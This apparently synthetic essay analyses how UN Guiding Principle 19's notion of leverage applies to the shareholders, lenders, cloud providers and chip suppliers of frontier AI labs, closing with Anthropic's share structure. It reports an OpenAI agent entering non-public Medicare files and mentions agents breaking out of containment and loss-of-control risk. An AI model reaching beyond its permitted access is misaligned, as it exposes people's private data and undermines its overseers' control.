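# Leverage under UN Guiding Principle 19 and the backers of AI labs

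## Principle 19, AI labs and their backers

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights are 31 principles on how states and companies should prevent and remedy human rights harms caused by business. The UN Human Rights Council endorsed them in June 2011. Principle 19 covers how a company should act once it has found a harm or the risk of one. How much it should do depends partly on its leverage, meaning its ability to change the wrongful practices of the party behind the harm. The usual examples are a clothing brand whose supplier uses child labour and a bank whose borrower evicts a village. Frontier AI labs, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, now have backers in a similar position. These companies own shares in the labs, lend to them, rent them servers or sell them chips.

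### Status and structure

John Ruggie, the UN Secretary-General's special representative from 2005 to 2011, wrote the Principles. An earlier UN draft would have put companies directly under the same range of human rights duties states accept by treaty. Business and campaign groups fought over it, few governments backed it, and the UN's Commission on Human Rights declined to act. Ruggie took a more modest approach. *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (Ruggie, 2011) creates no new obligations in international law but sets out what existing standards imply for states and companies.

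A company that ignores Principle 19 breaks no treaty, and legal liability remains mostly a matter for national law. Ruggie still did not consider the Principles optional. The responsibility to respect human rights applies to every company, whatever its size or sector, beyond what local law requires. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, adopted the same language on business partners when it revised its guidelines for multinational companies in 2011, and governments run offices that hear complaints under those guidelines.

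The Principles have three parts: the state's duty to protect people from abuse, the company's responsibility to respect human rights, and the victim's access to a remedy. Principle 19 belongs to the second part. Each Principle comes with an official explanation, the Commentary. In 2012 the UN human rights office, working with Ruggie, published an Interpretive Guide, *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights*. The Interpretive Guide doesn't change or add to the Principles, but most of the working definitions come from it.

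Principle 13 sets out a company's basic responsibility to avoid causing or contributing to harm through its own activities, and to seek to prevent or reduce harm that a business partner does in connection with the company's operations, products or services. Principle 17 turns this into a continuing process called human rights due diligence. The company identifies who might suffer harm through its own activities or its partners' (Principle 18), acts on the findings (Principle 19), checks whether the response worked (Principle 20) and reports on it to outsiders (Principle 21).

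The internal half of Principle 19, which readers tend to skip, requires a company to give somebody at the right level the job of dealing with the harm, and to have budgets and decision-making that allow a real response. At a cloud provider, for example, the staff who negotiate the contract with an AI lab would talk early to the staff who assess what the lab might do with the servers. Under the external half, the appropriate action depends on how the company is involved in the harm and how much leverage it has.

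### Who the backers are

Frontier AI labs have four kinds of backers. The table gives examples for OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

| Kind of backer | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | Microsoft, SoftBank | Amazon, Google |
| Lenders | JPMorgan Chase and other banks, through a $4 billion credit line of 2024 | Morgan Stanley and other banks, through a $2.5 billion credit line of 2025 |
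| Cloud providers | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave, Amazon | Amazon, Google, Microsoft |
| Chip suppliers | Nvidia, AMD | Nvidia, Google, Amazon |

Some companies both invest in AI labs and supply them. Microsoft owns part of OpenAI and rents it servers. Amazon and Google each own part of Anthropic, host its models and design some of the chips those models run on. Nvidia has invested in both labs and sells chips for their computing. Each role counts separately under Principle 19 because it connects the company to a lab's conduct in a different way and gives it different means of pressing for change.

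Three other large labs have no outside backers of their own because they are part of larger companies: Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, Meta's AI lab is part of Meta, and xAI is part of SpaceX. A pension fund that wants to invest in Google DeepMind has to buy shares in Alphabet, which also sells advertising and runs a search engine, and any influence the fund has over the lab passes through Alphabet's management.

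### Causing, contributing, and being directly linked

A company causes a harm when its own conduct is enough to bring the harm about. If a lab uses its own model to screen job applicants and the model marks down applicants of one race, the lab causes the harm, because nobody else's decision was necessary. Under the Commentary to Principle 19, the lab should take the necessary steps to stop or prevent the harm.

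Contributing to harm involves at least two parties. One of the Interpretive Guide's examples is a buyer that changes its product requirements at the last minute without adjusting the deadline or the price, which pushes suppliers into breaching labour standards. An investor in an AI lab would do something similar if it made its next payment conditional on a release date so early that the lab had to drop its safety tests. If the untested model's responses then encourage vulnerable users to hurt themselves, the investor has contributed to that harm. It should end its contribution by dropping the condition, then use its leverage to reduce any remaining harm "to the greatest extent possible", in the words of the Commentary.

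Most backers will fall into the third case. A company is "directly linked" to a harm when a business partner causes it and the company hasn't contributed, but the harm is connected to the company's own operations, products or services. For example, a cloud provider might rent servers to a lab on terms that forbid political surveillance. The lab then breaks the terms and runs a service that identifies dissidents from their private messages. The cloud provider neither wanted nor encouraged this, but the service runs on its servers.

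Here Ruggie's Commentary calls the situation "more complex" and gives no single instruction. The provider has to consider its leverage over the lab, how crucial the relationship is to its own business, how severe the abuse is, and whether ending the relationship would hurt people. It should use any leverage it has. If it has none, it should look for ways to gain some, and if it can't, it should consider ending the relationship.

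The category also determines whether a company owes a remedy. Under Principle 22, a company that causes or contributes to a harm should provide a remedy or cooperate in one. A company that is only directly linked to the harm doesn't have to, though it may choose to help. A backer therefore has an interest in describing itself as only directly linked. Banks have already made a similar argument. According to BankTrack (2017), a campaign group that monitors bank lending, the Thun Group of banks claimed in a January 2017 discussion paper that banks would not generally cause or contribute to harm arising from their clients' operations. BankTrack asked the UN human rights office for its view.

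The UN human rights office (OHCHR) did not accept the blanket exemption. It agreed that many of the harms associated with a bank's financial products may fall into the directly linked category. But a bank can contribute to harm by giving a client an incentive to cause it, or by making it easier, which can happen through inaction. If the bank knew or should have known of a human rights risk in a project and took no step to get the client to reduce it, it may have contributed to the harm that followed. If it knew of the risk and took reasonable steps, it would in principle remain directly linked even if those steps failed. Trivial or minor effects don't count as contribution.

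OHCHR also says that a company can move over time from being directly linked to an abuse to contributing to it. A bank that learns of a client's continuing abuse and keeps failing to take reasonable steps in response may end up contributing to it. The same reasoning applies to other companies. The cloud provider in the example above starts out directly linked. If journalists then report on the surveillance service and the provider renews the contract without raising the matter, its position a year later is much weaker.

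### Shareholders and lenders as business partners

All this assumes that owning shares in a lab, or lending to it, creates a "business relationship" under the Principles, which don't mention institutional investors. The Interpretive Guide counts both minority and majority holdings in joint ventures, which gives some support to that reading, but a fund that owns two per cent of a lab is hardly in a joint venture with it.

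In 2013, two cases under the OECD guidelines concerned investors with minority stakes in a company over which there were human rights concerns, according to IHRB's *How the OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises Relate to Investors* (2013). The investors were the Dutch pension manager APG and Norway's Norges Bank. SOMO, a Dutch research organisation, asked the UN human rights office whether the Guiding Principles covered such holdings. The office replied in April 2013. It began by acknowledging that the Principles "do not explicitly reference institutional investors" and then noted that they apply to all enterprises regardless of sector, according to the passage quoted in Social Watch's *The Call to Stop Corporate Human Rights Abuses*. In November the office sent the OECD further advice on what "directly linked" means for minority shareholdings.

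OHCHR's 2017 advice is clearer about lenders. OHCHR wrote that providing a financial product or service creates a business relationship between bank and client. It added a limit that matters a good deal for AI labs: the harm must be linked to the financial product itself, not just to the client.

Roel Nieuwenkamp, who chaired the 2011 negotiations on the OECD guidelines, illustrated this limit in a note published by the OECD (2014). In his example, a shoe brand buys from a manufacturer that also makes T-shirts for another buyer in a separate factory. The brand has a direct link to abuses in the making of its shoes, including those several suppliers down the chain, but no link to abuses in the T-shirt factory. Nieuwenkamp also rejected the idea of "indirect linkage", saying that a direct link either exists or does not. He admitted that the negotiators had run out of time to work out what this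 meant for finance, although everyone agreed that the financial sector was covered.

By the reasoning in the shoe example, some of an AI lab's backers can be directly linked to a harm while others aren't. OpenAI rents servers from several companies. If one of its models does harm while running on Oracle's machines, Oracle is directly linked to that harm, but a cloud provider whose machines weren't used to train or run the model probably isn't. The same distinction would apply to a lender whose loan paid for one data centre. A shareholder that bought newly issued stock can't separate itself from the harm as easily, because its money went into the company as a whole. The T-shirt defence looks weak for these shareholders, though the texts don't address their case and an investor could dispute this.

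OECD Watch, a network of campaign groups, reported in 2021 that the UN human rights office had confirmed that banks also have responsibilities over companies whose shares they hold for clients. The case concerned the Swiss bank UBS and the Chinese surveillance-camera maker Hikvision. This matters most for Alphabet and Meta, which are publicly traded, because banks hold large amounts of listed stock for clients.

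### Whether AI risk is an "adverse impact"

Principle 19 applies only where there is an actual or potential adverse human rights impact. The Interpretive Guide defines such an impact as an action that takes away or weakens a person's ability to enjoy their human rights. These include at least the rights in the Universal Declaration and the two UN covenants of 1966, such as the rights to life, health, privacy, work and a fair trial.

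Some AI harms fit this easily. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent (an AI system that carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision) gained access to non-public files of Medicare, the US government's health insurance programme for older and some disabled people. If the files contained information about identifiable patients, the access was an actual impact on their right to privacy. OpenAI would then have caused the impact and be responsible for preventing a repetition and helping to put things right. If the files were purely administrative, it is harder to identify anyone who was harmed, and the incident is better treated as evidence of a potential impact.

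The difference between the two readings is fairly small for a backer that had no hand in the episode. It owes no remedy under either one, even if it hosted or funded the agent. But the Interpretive Guide observes that an actual abuse often shows the risk of another, and OHCHR's test for banks covers what the bank knew or should have known. After June 2026, a backer of OpenAI would struggle to claim that it could not have foreseen an agent getting into files that were closed to it.

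The larger fears about AI concern things that haven't happened, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, or a system escaping its developers' control and becoming impossible to stop. Under the Interpretive Guide, a potential impact is one that may occur but has not yet, and a company should act to prevent it or make it less likely. Mass death would remove people's enjoyment of the right to life, so by these definitions alone, catastrophic AI risk is a potential adverse impact.

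The rules on severity support the same conclusion. Severity has three measures: scale (how grave the harm is), scope (how many people it affects) and irremediability (how far it is impossible to restore the victims to where they were). An impact can be severe on any one of them. An AI catastrophe would be extreme on all three, and human extinction would leave nobody to receive a remedy. The Interpretive Guide says that, unlike in ordinary risk management, a low probability doesn't by itself justify giving a severe human rights impact lower priority. A company also may not weigh the cost of prevention against the cost of being held to account, or offset a failure to respect some people's rights by benefiting the rights of others. That last rule is a problem for the common industry argument that the cures AI may bring justify the dangers of building it quickly.

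The Commentary defines leverage as the ability to change the "wrongful practices" of the party doing the harm, but the Principles contain no separate test of wrongfulness. Although developing a powerful model is legal nearly everywhere, that doesn't settle whether it is wrongful, because the responsibility to respect human rights goes beyond national law. The most natural reading is to judge conduct, as OHCHR does for contribution. On this reading, it is wrongful to release a model after skipping tests that would have exposed a known danger, or to run agents without adequate containment after they have already broken out once. Building AI with reasonable precautions would not be wrongful, even though some risk remains. Someone who believes that no precautions now available are reasonable for the most advanced systems will conclude that developing them is itself wrongful, and nothing in the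 text rules that out. That disagreement is about the facts of AI safety, which the Guiding Principles can't resolve.

A more basic objection is that speculative catastrophe doesn't belong in a human rights framework at all. Ruggie designed due diligence to find "specific impacts on specific people, given a specific context of operations" (Commentary to Principle 18). A company is supposed to identify and consult the people who may suffer. A mining company can consult the villages downstream, but a runaway AI system could harm everybody, including people not yet born, and no company can consult them all. The severity rule also distorts priorities. If low probability never counts against high severity, any catastrophe that someone can describe goes to the top of the list, and underpaid workers who label training data or patients whose records leak drop to the bottom. A framework developed in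 response to sweatshops and evictions could then neglect the people it was meant to protect.

Part of this objection is sound. The Principles set no minimum probability below which a company can ignore a harm, and the severity rule, read literally, would let a backer spend all its effort on remote scenarios. But other parts of the framework partly limit this. Due diligence covers harm that a partner may do in connection with the company's own products or services, so a backer has to show how its servers or money could lead to the harm, and a vague story about the future doesn't show that. According to the Interpretive Guide, others will judge a company that could not reasonably have foreseen an abuse by how well and how quickly it responds. Under Principle 24, severity decides only the order in which a company addresses harms when it can't address them all at once, and the company still has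 to address the less severe ones. If direct consultation isn't possible, the Commentary allows a company to consult independent experts instead.

The two dangers probably differ mainly in how foreseeable they are. The danger that an agent will get into systems it has no business in is no longer speculative, and a backer can ask a lab precise questions about it. The danger that a much more capable system will one day escape all control rests on arguments that informed people dispute. In practice, though, the tests, access limits and containment that a backer would press for after the Medicare episode are also among the first things that someone worried about loss of control would want, so a backer can act on the first danger without settling the dispute over the second.

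## What leverage means and how it differs from responsibility

In the United Nations Commentary to Principle 19, Ruggie wrote that a company has leverage when it has "the ability to effect change in the wrongful practices of an entity that causes ...". The OECD's 2011 guidelines contain almost the same sentence, which OECD Watch's *Commentary Ch. II Paragraph 19* reproduces.

The United Nations Interpretive Guide widens this slightly to include parties that contribute to the harm without causing it. The wider wording suits AI better. If a fraudster uses a lab's chatbot to write thousands of scam messages, the fraudster causes the loss and the lab at most contributes to it. The lab's cloud provider can do nothing about the fraudster, but it may be able to get the lab to block that kind of use, which counts as leverage under the Interpretive Guide.

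### The wording

"Ability" covers what a company could do, whether or not it does it. A cloud provider that never raises safety with a lab may have as much leverage as one that raises it every month. Shift, a non-profit that advises companies on the Guiding Principles, observes that every company sometimes lacks enough leverage or fails to see the leverage it has. Some companies also reduce their own leverage by how they set up a relationship. Shift's *Business relationships with limited influence to address risk to people* gives the example of a bank in a syndicated loan (one made jointly by several lenders) that relies on another party's human rights checks. The bank probably ends up knowing less about the borrower, and so has less to raise with it.

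To "effect" change is to bring it about, so a shareholder whose letters to a lab produce only polite replies has no leverage. The change can come from persuasion as well as force. Shift distinguishes between obliging a partner to deal with a problem, persuading it to, and getting it to discuss the matter, and suggests that persuasion may change behaviour more often than obligation does. The change can also be partial. Companies use leverage to prevent or mitigate harm, and the Interpretive Guide defines mitigation as reducing the extent of a harm or, if the harm hasn't happened yet, its likelihood. A lender that gets a lab to test for two of five known dangers has some leverage over the lab's testing.

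The phrase "wrongful practices" ties leverage to particular conduct. A chip supplier may be able to persuade a lab to buy a newer chip but have no say in how the lab tests its models. That is commercial influence, but it isn't leverage in Ruggie's sense. A backer can also have a lot of leverage over one practice and almost none over another. For example, a cloud provider may be able to shut down a surveillance service that runs on its servers but not change how the lab treats the workers who label its data. So it makes little sense to ask how much leverage Microsoft has over OpenAI without naming the practice.

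### Delay, help from others, and cost

Suppose a cloud provider could delay a model's release by six weeks by withholding servers, but couldn't stop it. If the lab had planned to skip a safety test and uses the six weeks to run it, the provider has changed the wrongful practice. If the lab releases the same untested model six weeks later, the practice hasn't changed, but the delay might still reduce the harm, for example if software companies used the time to fix weaknesses that the model could exploit. Ruggie's sentence is about practices, so it doesn't settle whether such a delay counts as leverage. It probably does, but only if someone uses the time to reduce the harm, because the purpose of leverage under Principle 19 is to prevent or mitigate harm.

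Influence that works only if others join in is harder to classify. Ten shareholders with two per cent each might get a lab to change course when none could alone. Ruggie treats collaboration in the Commentary as a way for a company to increase leverage it lacks, which suggests that the single shareholder doesn't have leverage yet. The Interpretive Guide, however, counts the ability to bring other companies along as a source of leverage.

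Wood (2012), in *The Case for Leverage-Based Corporate Human Rights Responsibility*, argues that the relevant ability is what a company can do together with others. He cites a case in which customers in a bar watched a rape and did nothing. Even if no single customer could have stopped it, he argues, each had a responsibility to try to get the others to act. The two readings have much the same practical result, since either way the shareholder ought to start by contacting the other nine.

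The definition of leverage doesn't mention cost. A chip supplier that could make a lab change its practices by refusing to sell to it has leverage, even if the refusal would wipe out a large part of the supplier's sales. Ruggie also set no cost limit when he wrote that a company with leverage should exercise it. He considered the company's own interests mainly in the decision to end a relationship, where it matters how crucial the partner is. Cost does affect leverage indirectly. If a lab knows that carrying out a threat would ruin the company making it, the lab may not believe the threat, and then the company lacks the leverage it appears to have.

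### The seven factors in Box 6

The Interpretive Guide has a list, in its Box 6, of what leverage may come from:

- (a) whether the company has some direct control over the other party;
- (b) the terms of the contract between them;
- (c) how large a share of the other party's business the company accounts for;
- (d) whether it can reward better conduct, for example with future business, a better reputation or help with capacity-building;
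- (e) how much the other party's reputation gains from the relationship, and would lose if the company withdrew;
- (f) whether it can get other companies or organisations to improve their own conduct, including through business associations;
- (g) whether it can get local or central government to require better conduct from the other party, through regulation, monitoring or sanctions.

The list is open-ended and unranked. One factor may be enough, and the Guide does not explain how to weigh a strong contract against a small share of the business.

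### Shift's five categories

Shift's 2013 scheme sorts leverage into five categories by how far a company has to go beyond its ordinary business to use it. *Traditional commercial leverage* comes from a company's routine dealings with partners, such as contracts, audits, bidding criteria, questionnaires, and incentives like price, volume and long-term orders. A company can also use *broader business leverage* alone, but this takes less routine steps such as capacity-building, pointing to international standards, or making sure that all its departments give the partner the same message. The other three categories involve outsiders. A company can act *together with business partners*, for example by agreeing shared requirements for suppliers. It can use *bilateral engagement*, dealing separately with a government, a campaign group or another company that can provide part of the solution. Or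 it can join a *multi-stakeholder collaboration*, in which companies, governments and civil society organisations act together.

Shift also advises companies to look for "moments of traction", when a partner is more likely to listen. Its examples include contract negotiations, the renewal of a service agreement and the disbursement of funds. For the backer of an AI lab, these would be the weeks before it signs or renews a cloud contract or pays the next instalment of an investment. An investor that pays the full amount up front has fewer such moments.

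Neither list fits the backers of AI labs exactly, so it is more useful to divide their leverage into five kinds: ownership, commercial, contractual, capacity-building (together with reputation) and collective. The older lists correspond roughly to these kinds as follows.

| Kind of leverage | Box 6 factors | Shift's categories |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | (a) | No category of its own |
| Commercial | (c), and future business under (d) | Traditional commercial: bidding criteria, price, volume, long-term business |
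| Contractual | (b) | Traditional commercial: contracts, audits |
| Capacity-building and reputation | The rest of (d), and (e) | Broader business |
| Collective | (f), (g) | With business partners; bilateral engagement; multi-stakeholder |

Shift puts contracts under traditional commercial leverage, which makes sense for a clothing brand because the brand that places the orders usually also writes the terms. With AI labs, a company can have market power without useful contract terms, or the reverse. A chip supplier may be very hard to replace but have sold its chips with no conditions on their use. A bank whose loan the lab could easily refinance may still hold a covenant (a promise in the loan contract) that gives it the right to information. The chip supplier's leverage lasts as long as its market position, while the bank's ends with the loan. A contract can also reduce a company's leverage,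 and the Interpretive Guide warns against signing terms that limit a company's own ability to deal with human rights risks. A cloud provider would be accepting such a limit if it promised a lab uninterrupted service with no exception for abuse.

### Lists written for buyers

Both lists come out of work on supply chains. Shift's *Respecting Human Rights Through Global Supply Chains* (2012) reports on a workshop for companies in which leverage over suppliers was a main theme. The Interpretive Guide's first example of a harm that a partner causes is a supplier that breaks its contract and uses child labour. Shift also names joint-venture partners, customers and governments as parties a company may want to influence, and the Guide's second example is a government that clears people off land. But most of the tools, such as bidding criteria, order volumes and supplier questionnaires, are useful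 only to a company that is buying something.

The backers of an AI lab mostly sell to it or finance it, so some of the factors have to be applied in reverse. Factor (c) changes the most. A clothing brand applies it by working out how much of a factory's output it buys. According to Peace Brigades International's *“Appropriate Action” and the use of Leverage* (2020), a fact sheet prepared with lawyers from Simmons & Simmons, even big brands such as H&M and Primark may take only 5 per cent of a factory's production. A cloud provider that buys nothing from a lab would have no leverage under factor (c), even if the lab couldn't operate for a day without its servers. For sellers and financiers, the sensible measure is the share of the lab's computing or money that comes from them, and how hard it would be for the lab to replace.

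Size can also weaken a company's leverage. A factory that sells most of its output to one brand depends on that brand, and a cloud company that sells most of its services to one lab depends on that lab in the same way. A seller that applies factor (c) without reversing it could take a large and growing account with a lab as a sign of leverage, when the account may be the reason it can't press the lab on anything.

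The change to factor (d) is simpler. A buyer can offer future orders, a seller can offer earlier access to scarce chips or a better price, and an investor can offer to take part in the next funding round. For a seller, the equivalent of Shift's bidding criteria is the set of checks it makes before accepting a customer. Control, the ability to bring in other companies, and the ability to go to governments apply in the same way to buyers, sellers and financiers.

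### Should leverage give way to partnership?

Some people who work on supply chains now think the concept was a mistake. Dickson, in *Has the concept of “leverage” had its day?*, writes that she once firmly believed in it. She is president and co-founder of Better Buying, which collects suppliers' ratings of the brands they sell to. She objects that the concept rests on the assumptions that the buyer has power and should use it forcefully, and that the supplier is what keeps workers from decent conditions. She would replace it with "partnership". In her version of Ruggie's sentence, buyers and suppliers together have the ability to change the wrongful practices of the entities that cause the harm. She believes this would push buyers to look at their own purchasing practices and have more honest conversations with suppliers.

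She has a point about purchasing practices. A buyer that pushes a factory's prices down and then sends in auditors has little standing to lecture it. But under Principle 19, such a buyer is already considered to be contributing to the harm, and is expected to change its own conduct as well as the supplier's. Partnership and leverage also seem to coexist in practice. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Summary of business relationships learning dialogue* describes companies moving towards "collaboration and partnership" with their business partners while also writing human rights into contracts, which they regard as a source of leverage.

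Her rewording is also no use when the partner refuses to cooperate. If the ability to change things belongs to both sides jointly, a company whose partner refuses has no leverage. Ruggie's wording covers that company, and under it the company should look for more leverage.

The criticism is much weaker for AI labs. Dickson is worried about large Western brands ordering around factories that depend on them, and a lab that several of the world's largest companies are competing to supply isn't in that position. The more likely danger is that backers get too close to the lab. Most of them make money when it grows, and some own part of it. A shareholder that sees itself mainly as the lab's partner may find it harder to object to a release that will raise the value of its shares. Her advice to look at one's own conduct still applies to backers, since one that demands fast growth is poorly placed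 to argue for slower, more careful testing.

### Control and complicity

Control is only one source of leverage, factor (a), though people often treat the two as the same. Ruggie (2008), in *Clarifying the Concepts of “Sphere of influence” and “Complicity”*, rejected using control to mark how far a company's responsibility extends, because companies could then have ignored the conduct of any supplier they didn't legally control. Leverage also includes influence that falls short of control. Alphabet controls Google DeepMind and can give it instructions. Amazon has only a minority stake in Anthropic and can't do that, but it may still be able to change what Anthropic does.

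Unlike complicity, which concerns what a company has done, leverage concerns what it could do. Ruggie wrote that, in essence, a company is complicit when it knowingly contributes to another's abuse. He cited a UN study of 320 allegations against companies, 41 per cent of which concerned indirect involvement. He drew the legal meaning mainly from international criminal law, under which a person aids and abets a crime by knowingly giving help that has a substantial effect on it. The help doesn't have to be necessary to the crime, and the helper doesn't have to want the crime to happen. Simply being present in a country where abuses take place, or profiting from them, is unlikely to be enough for legal liability.

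Leverage and responsibility can overlap when a powerful bystander stays silent. International courts have convicted people who were silently present at a crime, but only when their presence had the effect of encouraging or legitimising it, and Ruggie noted that all of them held some kind of superior status. He cautioned against applying standards for individuals to companies. But according to the Interpretive Guide, the public may regard a company as complicit if it fails to speak out about abuse connected to its own business when there are principled reasons to do so. If a lab's largest investor and a small lender both stayed silent through a scandal, the investor would be more exposed to that charge, even though neither had done anything.

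### Ruggie's case

A separate dispute, over whether power over a wrongdoer can itself create a responsibility to act, began with the phrase "sphere of influence". In 2000 the UN Global Compact, a scheme in which companies commit to ten principles of responsible conduct, asked its members to apply those principles within their sphere of influence. People usually pictured this sphere as concentric circles, with employees in the middle, then suppliers, the marketplace, the community and governments. The drafters of the failed UN text that preceded the Guiding Principles then used the phrase to define the scope of companies' legal obligations. Ruggie argued against this in his 2008 report.

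He began with the ambiguity of "influence". It can mean impact, when a company's activities or relationships harm people's rights, or leverage over somebody else who is causing harm or could prevent it. The circles mixed the two meanings by including both a village downstream that a factory might poison and a government that the factory's owner could only lobby.

The responsibility to respect human rights covers a company's impact, because respecting rights essentially means not infringing them, but it covers leverage only in particular circumstances. Ruggie argued that making leverage a general basis for responsibility means accepting that "can implies ought", so that anyone able to improve a situation is obliged to. He rejected this because companies would then be responsible for abuses they had neither caused nor contributed to, whenever they had some influence over the perpetrator.

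He also thought it undesirable to require companies to act wherever they had influence, especially over governments. In a 2010 report that Wood quotes, he described a large company in a small, poor country that takes on more and more of the work of government, with no democratic mandate, while the state loses its incentive to build its own capacity. A government could also exploit such a rule by neglecting its duties and waiting for public pressure to make a company step in. A government that didn't want to regulate AI labs, for example, could leave their supervision to Nvidia.

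He concluded that the scope of a company's responsibility depends on the harm that may result from its activities and from the relationships connected to them. Leverage matters only afterwards, when the company has to decide what to do. Peace Brigades International's fact sheet also treats leverage as affecting a company's options but not the scope of its responsibility.

The weak step in the argument is the one about "can implies ought". Ruggie shows that leverage alone doesn't create a responsibility, but it may still be part of what creates one.

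### Wood's case

Wood agrees that leverage isn't enough by itself to create responsibility. He writes that a prosperous Canadian company with no connection to Cambodia has no duty to help Cambodian children just because it could. But he thinks responsibility based only on a company's own impact leaves too much out. Many harms come from the interaction of many parties, and nobody can work out who contributed what. If responsibility requires contribution, nobody is responsible for those harms.

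His counter-example is rescue. Most people accept that a passer-by should pull a drowning child out of a pond. The passer-by did nothing to put the child there, and the duty depends on being able to help, since somebody who can't swim doesn't have it. So ability can be part of the source of a duty. The duty to rescue applies to complete strangers, which is why philosophers usually limit it to emergencies and to help that costs the rescuer little. Wood's proposal is to apply it only to companies that already have some connection to the situation, and then to relax the other conditions. On his account a company has a responsibility to use its leverage when four things are true:

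1. It has a morally significant connection to the victim or the wrongdoer. This can be a relationship with one of them, or a close link between the company's products and the interest under threat, as with a maker of glue that children sniff.
2. It can make an appreciable contribution to improving the situation, alone or with others.
3. It can do so at modest cost, though a closer connection justifies a higher cost.
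4. The threat to human rights is substantial.

The responsibility is a matter of degree, and it requires a reasonable effort, not a result. Wood also thinks it can never require a company to put itself out of business, whereas a company that is itself causing harm may have to close if that is the only way to stop. He admits that words like "appreciable" and "modest" are vague, but argues that companies already cope with vague standards in negligence law and financial disclosure. He also argues that the same reasoning obliges companies to use leverage to do good as well as to prevent harm, which is further than most readers of the Principles would go.

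Wood believes Ruggie had conceded part of this by 2011, because the final Principles also cover companies that are directly linked to a harm but don't contribute to it. Wood argues that such a company's responsibility must come from its ability to influence the party that does contribute. He calls this a modest version of leverage-based responsibility.

This is a good argument, but the rest of the Commentary counts against it. A directly linked company with no leverage still has to look for some or consider leaving. If the responsibility came from leverage, a company without any would be free to do nothing. The link seems to create the responsibility, while leverage determines what the company can do about it, which was Ruggie's view all along. Wood could answer that looking for leverage and leaving are also abilities, but almost every company has those, so they can't explain why one company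 is responsible and another isn't.

The dispute also affected ISO 26000, a voluntary guide to social responsibility that the International Organization for Standardization published in 2010. According to Wood, the 2009 draft contained several statements that responsibility grows with leverage. Ruggie wrote to the working group that November to object, and its leaders rewrote the main passages in consultation with his team. They missed some, including one in the clause on labour practices, which in the published version still links a high level of influence with a high level of responsibility to use it.

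### A powerful backer with no link to the harm

The two views differ when a company has a lot of influence over a lab but nothing to do with the harm. Suppose a fault in one of OpenAI's models shows users each other's private conversations, and OpenAI is slow to fix it. Oracle has no part in the harm, because the model was trained and runs entirely on Microsoft's servers. But OpenAI is waiting for Oracle to open a new data centre, and a phone call from Oracle's chief executive would get the fault fixed within a day.

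On Ruggie's view, Oracle has no responsibility under Principle 19, because the harm isn't linked to its operations, products or services. Oracle could still make the call, since Ruggie objected only to treating leverage by itself as an obligation, not to companies using it voluntarily to support human rights. On Wood's view, Oracle ought to call, because it has a business relationship with the wrongdoer, it can make a real difference, a phone call takes almost no effort, and the threat to users' privacy is substantial. If OpenAI ignored the call, Oracle probably wouldn't have to cancel the data centre, because Wood requires companies to act only when the cost is modest.

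If Oracle had no dealings with the lab, the two would probably agree that Oracle has no responsibility. Wood discusses a Norwegian oil company operating in Nigeria when a court in another Nigerian state sentences a young woman to death by stoning. The company has no business in that state and no connection to the case, so he concludes that it has no responsibility to protest.

Wood seems to have the better moral argument about the phone call, since it is hard to think of a good reason for Oracle to stay silent, but Ruggie's view is the stronger reading of Principle 19. So a campaigner who wants to hold a backer to the Guiding Principles has to show how the backer's money, chips or servers connect it to the harm. Without that connection, the campaigner can still argue that a company with so much influence ought to use it, but only on moral grounds like Wood's. The difference will matter more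 for cloud providers and chip suppliers, whose hardware may never have been used for a given model, than for shareholders that bought newly issued stock.

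## Leverage through ownership

Alphabet has direct control over Google DeepMind (factor (a) in Box 6), but no outside company has such control over OpenAI or Anthropic. A shareholder's influence over either lab depends on the rights its particular shares carry, and on how far the people in charge listen to shareholders who can't compel them.

### What a share can carry

Most shares carry votes. Shareholders in a US company elect its directors, usually every year, and vote on mergers and on changes to the charter, the company's founding document. They also vote on proposals from other shareholders, such as a request for a report on child safety, but the board can usually ignore a proposal that passes.

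A large investor may negotiate a seat on the board. Directors see internal papers and hire and fire the chief executive, so a seat can give the investor much more leverage than the votes of a small stake. The seat still doesn't let the investor give orders, because even a director nominated by a cloud provider owes loyalty to the company and all its shareholders.

Investors in private companies often sign separate agreements as well. A consent right lets an investor block a particular decision, such as a sale of the company. Microsoft had a similar power at OpenAI, which needed Microsoft's agreement to restructure in 2025 and spent months negotiating for it. An information right entitles an investor to accounts or forecasts that the public doesn't see. These agreements normally deal with money, but an investor could use an information right to get a lab's safety test results.

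Investors can have access to management without any legal right to it. A chief executive will return a call from a company that has invested billions of dollars, but may not return one from a small pension fund. Any shareholder can also threaten to sell, but the threat only worries management if the stake is large enough to move the share price.

### Anthropic's five classes of stock

Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, with an offer price of $83 a share. It has five classes of stock, and *Anthropic goes public* (Vonk, 2026) lists the holders of each.

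| Class | Holder | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders, employees | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| F | The seven co-founders, through a company called Founder LLC | A single share with 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | A single share that elects four of the seven directors | No |
| N | Amazon, Google, other suppliers, Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |
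| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few special matters | No |

The "general vote" elects the other three directors and decides most other shareholder questions, including shareholder proposals. The founders' Class F share always carries 50.1 per cent of this vote. Libnanews' *Anthropic* explains that the share has no fixed number of votes, so the number adjusts whenever Anthropic issues more Class A stock. Each founder has one vote inside Founder LLC, so any four of the seven can decide how the share is voted, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out.

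The founders also own Class A stock. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, each has about 1.6 per cent of the company's total voting power through personal holdings. They can vote those shares separately, but if all seven agree, they have about 61 per cent of the general vote.

The founders' control has no expiry date, but it can end if the number of eligible founders stays below three for 90 consecutive days. After a further 450 days, Anthropic would take back the Class F share without payment, and Class A holders would then decide the general vote. They still couldn't quickly replace the directors they elect, because the board would split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, as KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports.

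Anthropic set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust as a separate body in 2023. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, whom the company has tried to insulate from any financial interest in its success. The trustees choose their own successors. One of the five places was vacant when Anthropic filed its prospectus for selling shares to the public.

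The Trust's power is over the board. It can't dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, or set the company's strategy, but it could replace its four directors with people willing to do both. However, one of the four seats needs an additional approval, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), and the blogger thezvi concludes from a close reading of the October filing that the founders and employees acting together can overrule the Trust.

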